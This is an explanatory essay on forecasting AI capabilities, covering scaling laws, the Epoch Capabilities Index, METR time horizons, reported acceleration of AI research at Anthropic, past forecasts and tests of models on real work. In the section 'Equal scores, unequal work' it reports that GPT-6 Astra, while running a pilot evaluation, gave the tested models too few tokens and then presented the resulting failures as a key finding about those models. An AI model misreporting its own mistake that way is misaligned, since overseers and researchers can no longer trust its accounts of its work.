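OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15 to 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index at nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower index score. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no change in loss, while Fable 5.2 scored 9.5 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss 0.013 lower. A forecaster who knew the next model's loss exactly would still have to guess how much reinforcement learning would add. In Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a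 lower limit on what a model can do but no upper limit.

The two companies' losses cannot be compared because each company measures loss on its own data. OpenAI, for example, uses text from its own code. Pooling results by loss would require losses measured on the same text, and the published figures do not include these.

The relation between loss and capability also seems to have changed within a single company. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses and found that the losses had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. According to 机器之心, the capability index did not speed up as much. A curve fitted to models from 2022 to 2025 to predict capability from loss would therefore have overestimated progress in 2026.

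Compute has lost even more of its value as a guide. Faisal, citing Kaplan's post, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That total includes post-training and was considerably lower in many cases, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion of the announcement on LessWrong. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have led to runs of about 10^27 FLOP by 2026. Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the discussion, thought that the largest Claude models might well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

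Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he thinks has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He considers it possible that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Still, he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. The horizontal axis shows only the compute of the final training run, which is just part of the compute a developer uses.

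Many better algorithms are hard to allow for because the share of compute they save changes with scale, so they don't simply move the whole curve left by a fixed distance. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Such a design would make the curve steeper as well as moving it. Small models would show almost none of the benefit, so it would be hard to forecast from either a ladder or a pool of older models.

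Outsiders also have to rely on compute estimates that can be badly wrong. After Anthropic's announcement, Nesov lowered his guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models by about a factor of four. An error of that size shifts a model by 0.6 orders of magnitude along the compute axis. On a logistic curve from 0% to 100% with a steepness of 2, that is the difference between a score of 50% and one of 77%, a gap several times the 6-point error in Epoch AI's back-tests. Governments rely on compute too. 机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for their safety duties on frontier developers, and that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25.

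Some forecasters no longer start from compute. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, back-tested six methods on 38 models from many developers. Some methods started from compute and others from release date, and several first predicted an intermediate measure, such as Ruan and colleagues' first component or a rating based on users' votes between pairs of chatbots. To forecast agents' scores in software development and cybersecurity, it chose a method that predicts the users' rating from the release date, then the benchmark score from that rating.

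## Do trends over time forecast better than trends over size?

Apollo Research's method starts from a release date, so it needs no estimate of a model's compute. Release dates are public and exact, and a trend over time directly forecasts what models will be able to do by a given year. But models improve because developers use more compute, gather better data and find better methods, and a plot of capability against date combines all of these in one slope.

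A trend over time keeps its slope only while effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, keeps growing at the same rate. Suppose capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Forethought put the growth of training compute at fourfold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Together they multiply effective compute by 24 a year, or 1.38 orders of magnitude. If the growth of training compute fell to twofold a year, effective compute would grow by only 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, and the trend over time would become 22% less steep. A forecaster could not predict this change from earlier scores. The sixfold estimate is also very uncertain, with a range from no gain to 50-fold, so it is hard to know how much of the trend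 would continue if training compute stopped growing.

### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark cannot show a long trend, because models soon reach its ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by joining many benchmarks together. In the method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out, each model has one capability number C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

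score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic curve with its midpoint at D, so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The researchers fitted all these numbers together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks that were used. Because the scores determine only relative positions, the researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, the set of pronoun questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

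On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula's predicted scores for them on WinoGrande are 83% and 93%, a difference of only 10 points. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, the predicted scores would be 6% and 61%.

The best models' scores on the index rise in a straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The fit doesn't assume this trend, since it uses neither dates nor compute. Each benchmark has a ceiling, but the index can keep rising as long as people add harder benchmarks. The researchers think the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and most of the scores lie on the flat early part of the sigmoid.

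Epoch AI publishes the index in rescaled units. By its figures, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. In November 2026, its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The score was above the earlier trend and five points above the previous best, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate.

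In a back-test, a straight line fitted to the best models up to September 2024 erred in the same direction, slightly underestimating the following year. The researchers deliberately chose the least favorable cutoff, just before the first reasoning models, and every model that later raised the record was a reasoning model. When they let the line bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after.

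Such a bend is weak evidence on its own. In simulations where progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But in simulations with no change, it still falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

### METR's time horizon

An index score has no natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability in human working time instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person only seconds. Picking out which of four files is a shell script, for example, takes about three. Among the longest is an eight-hour job of making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. They timed professionals on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each one, and fitted a logistic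 curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person takes and β is the steepness. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, its 50% time horizon. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had one of 110 minutes. A line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubled about as fast but was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is 0.86, and the same curve makes the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which would be roughly half a minute for o3. Kwa and colleagues considered their data too limited to measure such high success rates, but the calculation shows how much a forecast depends on the success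 rate required.

They extended the trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A one-month horizon is 6.5 doublings from o3's, which would take until late 2028 at 207 days per doubling. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The same 6.5 doublings would take until autumn 2027 at the 2025 rate.

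The index and the horizon largely agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts a model's capability index, C, to a horizon in minutes with the formula e^(3.69C − 4.58), which explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The formula gives GPT-4 about 4 minutes, matching METR's estimate, and GPT-5 about 3 hours, where METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Because the formula is exponential, linear growth in the index means exponential growth in the horizon. If the index rose 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

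By early 2026 the test had too few hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. A test that a model nearly completes gives only a rough lower limit on its ability. METR (2026) had already written in January that it was working on raising the upper limit of its measurements.

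In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding.

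### What the horizon measures well, and what it doesn't

Critics of the METR plot mostly dispute the individual horizons, not the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. METR uses only successful human attempts, and including failed ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

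An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 207 days per doubling it shifts the date of any milestone by about eight months. The shift can be larger. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At the same rate, the trend would reach jobs that take a maintainer a month 1.3 to 2.4 years later than jobs that take a contractor a month. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task, for example if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

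Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task was for the models. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, near the start of this range, and the best models had passed 30 minutes by 2025, so part of the fast growth in between may come from the choice of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they note that METR used an expert's estimate rather than measured times for 29% of the tasks.

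The growth rate also differs between sets of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, about half the 143 days they found for models from 2024 on their original tasks. They suspected that the time estimates for the easier SWE-bench problems were too low. The original tasks all involved software or research, as METR acknowledged in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so a forecast for another kind of work needs its own trend.

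Cotra doubts that the measure will make sense for much longer tasks. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging a failing test, but a team can divide a month-long software project into parts. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model that reliably does 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size. The horizon would then measure little of any further progress.

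### Has the trend accelerated?

METR also had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

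The new rate is about 29 points a year, based on the figure in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), so the old rate was about 15. A forecast made in October 2025 by extending the old line would have been about 14 points too low a year later. It would probably still have been more accurate than a forecast from compute. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is under five times GPT-4's estimated compute. A curve over compute that assumed unchanged methods would have predicted only a modest gain for those models, while the old line over time predicted about half of Anthropic's actual gain.

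Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on analytical choices, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said the lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

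The shape of the change is also disputed. dprkay thinks the data fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos, the first of a larger class of model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Such a jump would not repeat every year, so this reading gives a lower forecast for 2027. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a jump alone could explain the public models' scores but not those of the unreleased models that METR also used. Outsiders can't extend the trend with those models or check most of METR's other reasons. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative.

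METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance in research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, the trend's slope now depends partly on the capability people use it to forecast.

### Forecasters' records

Trends over time should help people forecast scores by date, and the target dates of several such forecasts have passed. The table compares five of these forecasts with what happened.

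| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, MMLU by June 2023 | 63.4% | 67.6% in 2022 | Too low |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | 85% | About 75% | Too high |
| ryan_greenblatt, 50% horizon possible by August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too high |
| Cotra, 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February | Probably too low |
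| Ryan Greenblatt, speed-up of progress in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.9 times at Anthropic | Too low |

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development. The best SWE-bench score at the time was about 64%, according to a comment in tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, so the scenario's forecast required a gain of 21 points in under five months. Models gained about 11. Another commenter there read the scenario's chart as showing an 80% time horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon had just been measured at 25 minutes when they commented.

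Cotra made her forecast in January 2026 by extending the trend. Doubling a little less than twice a year from 5 hours gives somewhat under 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. Her 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

The forecasts that were too high assumed that growth would speed up during 2025. In 2026 growth did speed up, so the forecasts that roughly extended past growth were too low. *AI 2027* was too high on SWE-bench in 2025, but by Mowshowitz's reading, METR's November 2026 estimate put the acceleration of research several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

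Five forecasts can't show how often forecasters go wrong, especially since Cotra and Greenblatt wrote about theirs because those forecasts had missed. The forecasts also differ in kind, since Greenblatt's 8 hours was a possibility he had taken seriously, not a central estimate.

The timing of scores is hardest to predict on new benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. If the scores followed a logistic curve over those 14 months, they rose from 10% to 90% in about nine months. A forecaster who tested models once a year could have missed most of that rise between two tests.

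A first score of 5% gives very little information about such a climb. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also places Tier 4 among the benchmarks at the hard end of its scale, where the researchers expected the fit to overestimate difficulty. If it does, the forecast date will be too late even if the trend in capability is right.

### Is a slowdown near?

People who see an exponential trend in AI often reply that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts this but points out that we can't tell from it when the trend will bend. He gives examples of forecasters who predicted a bend too soon. United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates repeatedly showed the decline flattening out, but it continued. Each year, forecasters expected new solar power to stop growing, and it kept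 growing. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton School fitted curves to METR's data and predicted that the horizons would soon level off, but the next model was far above their curve.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict a bend in a trend is to understand what drives it. He thinks someone who doesn't should fall back on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a T / (T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is seven years and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

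That result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander applies the rule to T, the time since the trend last changed shape, and the Epoch index appears to have last changed in April 2024. With T equal to two years, the chance of another change within two years is 50%. If growth changed again in October 2025, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, T was only about one year in November 2026 and the chance is 67%. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of the next change, which could as easily be an acceleration as a slowdown. It is a good argument against being confident that a slowdown is about to begin, but it gives little reason to be confident that the trend will stay straight.

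The strongest case against the exponential charts comes from data on work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted the Epoch index into METR-style horizons and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. His conversion gave the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compared the same models on both measures, the gaps were 33-fold and 41-fold. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have if the METR trend had continued.

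Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to read the charts as a forecast of how much work AI will do, but a weaker reason to think progress is levelling off. It covers four months at one company, and it still shows growth, though slower and from a low starting point. The 26.7 hours is a conversion rather than a measurement, and in the exponential formula above, an error of half a unit of capability changes the horizon sixfold.

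Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks of every length were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 80% of the time, and any weaker model would have an 80% horizon close to zero. The measured horizon could then stay short while models improved a lot, just as faulty answer keys keep a perfect model from scoring 100% on a benchmark.

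A slowdown could also come from the inputs. In the example at the start, compute contributed 0.60 of the 1.38 orders of magnitude a year and better methods contributed 0.78. For total progress to double with no change in compute, methods would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates 2.5 to 3 times. She assumes that progress in methods depends equally on researchers' labor and on compute for experiments, rising with the square root of each, so doubling or tripling it takes four to nine times as much labor. Because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she thinks it may now take closer to ten times as much.

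For the same reason, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate. Cotra expects by default that it will, as better models automate more of the research, and that progress could then speed up further. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) agrees that a doubling counts against the view that scarce compute already prevents such a speed-up, but he thinks scarce compute could still prevent one later. Some of the best methods may work only in larger training runs. If so, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow the improvement in methods, and the trend over time would flatten by more than the 22% in the example.

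## Does a predicted score tell us what a model will be able to do?

A forecaster who extends one of these trends correctly gets a number, such as a loss, a benchmark score or a time horizon. Most people want to know what the next model could do, such as whether it could keep a company's accounts or break into its computers. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen admired how clean the loss curves were but asked, "How do we predict what emerges when?" A loss curve shows how much compute the next reduction in loss will take, but not at what loss a model becomes able to write a working program or plan a burglary.

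Gwern also thought that nothing in GPT-3's scores on benchmarks of the time, such as LAMBADA and WinoGrande, would have led anyone to expect its jokes and poems. Gwern was still willing to extend trend lines, and estimated by eye in the same essay that models with 10 trillion parameters would solve many benchmarks. But solving a benchmark, or reaching a lower loss, left unclear what a model could do in practice.

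*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes loss as highly predictable and specific abilities as unpredictable, comparing them to seasonal averages and daily weather. One of its examples is a series of Google models that write programs. The share of programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when the models doubled in size to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. The scoring method may account for part of such a jump, as it does for other emergent abilities.

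Ganguli and colleagues explain that any single task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the test text belongs to one kind of answer, and the loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 0.2. The chance of getting a five-token answer entirely right rises from almost zero (e^−10) to 37% (e^−1), but the average loss falls by only 0.00018. Under the Chinchilla law, giving Chinchilla ten times the parameters would lower its loss by about 250 times that amount, so nobody watching the average would notice that the model had learned to give these answers.

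### Steady or accelerating?

Even when a forecaster knows the next model's score, how big an advance it represents depends on the choice of vertical scale. Charts of the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon are nearly the same chart drawn on different scales. Progress looks steady on the first, because the index has risen in roughly a straight line, and explosive on the second, because the horizon has risen exponentially. The table starts from the original GPT-4's capability, adds the index's yearly gain of 0.55 three times, and converts each result to a horizon with the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The last column gives the predicted score on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3.

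| Year | Capability | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 6% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 26% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 65% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 90% |

All three columns describe the same models, whose capability rises by the same amount each year. The yearly gain in the horizon grows from 25 minutes to 3.2 hours and then to 24 hours. The benchmark score rises by 20 points, then 39, then 26, so progress appears to slow in the final year.

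Unlike a degree of temperature, a point on the index may not represent the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. The spacing comes from the logistic curve that the index assumes, which treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 50% to 73%. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well, and it would keep the models in much the same order but space them differently.

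Hours are a natural unit for the time horizon, but treating them as units of ability has strange consequences. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5, so on that scale one version update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The horizon may grow exponentially partly because the time a person needs tends to multiply as tasks get harder. A student might take a few seconds over a multiplication and several weeks over a problem from a graduate course. Steady growth in ability would then produce exponential growth in the horizon. Someone interested in economic value could still prefer to count hours, because employers pay for them, but a model that can do eight-hour tasks cannot necessarily do a day's work.

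A change of scale affects some forecasts much more than others. It does not alter which of two models is ahead, or the date when a known trend reaches a fixed level. A sudden change of pace also survives. If f is a smooth rescaling of capability C, the new scale rises at the rate

f′(C) · dC/dt

If the rate of progress suddenly doubles on one scale, it also doubles on every other scale f(C), because f′(C) is the same just before and just after the change. But a suitable f can turn a gradual acceleration into steady progress or a slowdown.

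This result requires a smooth scale, and a scale made by joining several sets of tests may not be smooth. If the newer tests separate models of similar ability more sharply than the older ones, the trend can bend upward where they replace the older ones, even though the models are improving at a constant rate. The index and the horizon both began rising faster around 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models and testers began to rely more on problems that need many steps. The same distortion may therefore affect both measures, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

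### Equal scores, unequal work

One way to avoid the question of scale is to give models real work and check whether the results are good enough to use. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Anson Ho argued for doing this regularly because benchmarks all seemed to run into the same bottlenecks. In February 2026 he gave models tasks from his own job, and they failed every one, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

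Epoch AI then extended the experiment to other staff. In the October round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that graders judged each task against a list of the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

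The index had also placed these two models close together, with overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The overall scores don't show that Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering, by 167 to 164.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in the next round, in November, met the standard for employees. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were nearly tied at the top of the index, but when people graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra had also scored 65% in October. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's gain of about five index points between its two models brought no improvement on these tasks.

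The errors in the October round suggest why a benchmark might miss such a gap. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that takes judgment. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. A test that checks only whether the code runs would not catch that mistake.

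A score of 65% also does not mean that a model can do 65% of the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. If a task had ten criteria and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten on 1.3% of tasks. At 82%, Fable 5.2's average, it would do so on 14%. The same arithmetic applies to exact-match scoring of sums. Real faults are not independent, but the gap between partial and complete success can be just as wide. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that, on a benchmark of long office projects, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria of any model but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

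The average can also understate progress over time, because removing tasks once models can do them holds it down. For example, Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

One set of real tasks also doesn't settle which model is better at work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. The researchers chose these fields because they expect the best models to matter most there. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. Someone who wants to know what the next model will do in a particular office would have to test it on that office's work.

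### What a general trend can still predict

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a general index can help predict particular abilities. Ruan and colleagues found that a single number accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores across eight benchmarks. Although Ganguli and colleagues emphasize surprises, they also note that loss tends to correlate on average with performance on many tasks, which is why scaling laws make large models a less risky investment.

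The correlation is more useful for comparing models that differ greatly in general capability, such as this year's models and those of two years ago, than for choosing between similarly capable current models. Suppose scores on a new test have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, and general capability explains 80% of their variance. A forecast from general capability will then typically be off by 20 × √0.2, or about 9 points. The same unexplained variation makes two equally capable models typically differ by about 13 points, so a 17-point gap like the one in Epoch AI's test is not surprising.

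The correlation might be weaker for real work than in this example, since Ruan and colleagues measured it among benchmarks, most of which test things that are easy to grade. But some evidence suggests that general progress carries over to real work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a freelance project, such as a building plan or a video, at least as well as the professional whom a client paid for it. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The researchers also gave the newer models better supporting software, which may account for some of the gain. One could have predicted from the benchmarks that these scores would rise, but not what they would be, and scores this low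 are little help in predicting when the trend will change.

### Abilities that nobody has measured

A trend needs at least two measurements, and many abilities have never been measured. Ganguli and colleagues point out that developers may not know about an ability until someone happens to type the right prompt. The makers of AI Dungeon, for instance, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic. Nobody normally tested language models as recommendation systems, so there was no trend to extend until the researchers thought to try it and found that larger models did better with hardly any examples to learn from.

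In the Epoch AI newsletter *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that the right forecasting method depends on whether models can already do a task. If they have some minimal competence, extending the trend is often more reliable for predicting the rate of progress. If they can't do it at all, he would reason from first principles about how much computing and data the task should need. As evidence that trends are weak, he cites a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. It omits question answering, programming, mathematics and image generation, which all seemed central by 2025.

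Erdil finds the same weakness in the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu assumes that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automating 23% of those would be profitable, or 4.6% of all tasks. Erdil considers this reasonable if AI only becomes a better version of the language models of 2024, but not if it learns to do tasks outside the original 20%.

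His own method starts from the human brain, which shows that a system with certain resources can do any task that people can. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Over a person's first thirty years, or about a billion seconds, that comes to 10^24 operations, which is less than the training compute of GPT-4. Developers already have enough compute and, for most tasks, enough data, so they lack only an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10^45 operations, by his estimate, and people have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 on AI.

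Erdil spreads the probability of finding the algorithm evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. If the total spent grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to about 10% to allow for errors in the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

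Because that calculation goes beyond the data, its result depends heavily on the assumed upper limit. If the limit were 10^35 instead of 10^45, the same reasoning would give between 33% and 60% before the halving. The method is better at showing that a flat performance trend is no evidence that a task is impossible for AI than at giving dates. It also gives a rough order in which AI will match people at different abilities. Erdil expects this to happen sooner for scientific reasoning than for seeing and moving, because evolution has given people much more efficient algorithms for seeing and moving.

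Some abilities, such as learning from practice, currently have no trend to extend. Epoch AI's page *The future of AI* reports that in July 2026, leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs of a board game and scored far below expert players. A line through those results would predict that models never progress. The experts' scores show that progress is possible, but not how long it will take.

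Forecasters can at least start measuring more abilities before they need to forecast them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a June 2026 proposal named after the US government's database of occupations, divides an AI company's research into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current models automate each one. Repeating the ratings would produce new trends in measures such as the share of tasks that models can do alone. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgment, and they invite readers to point out missing tasks.
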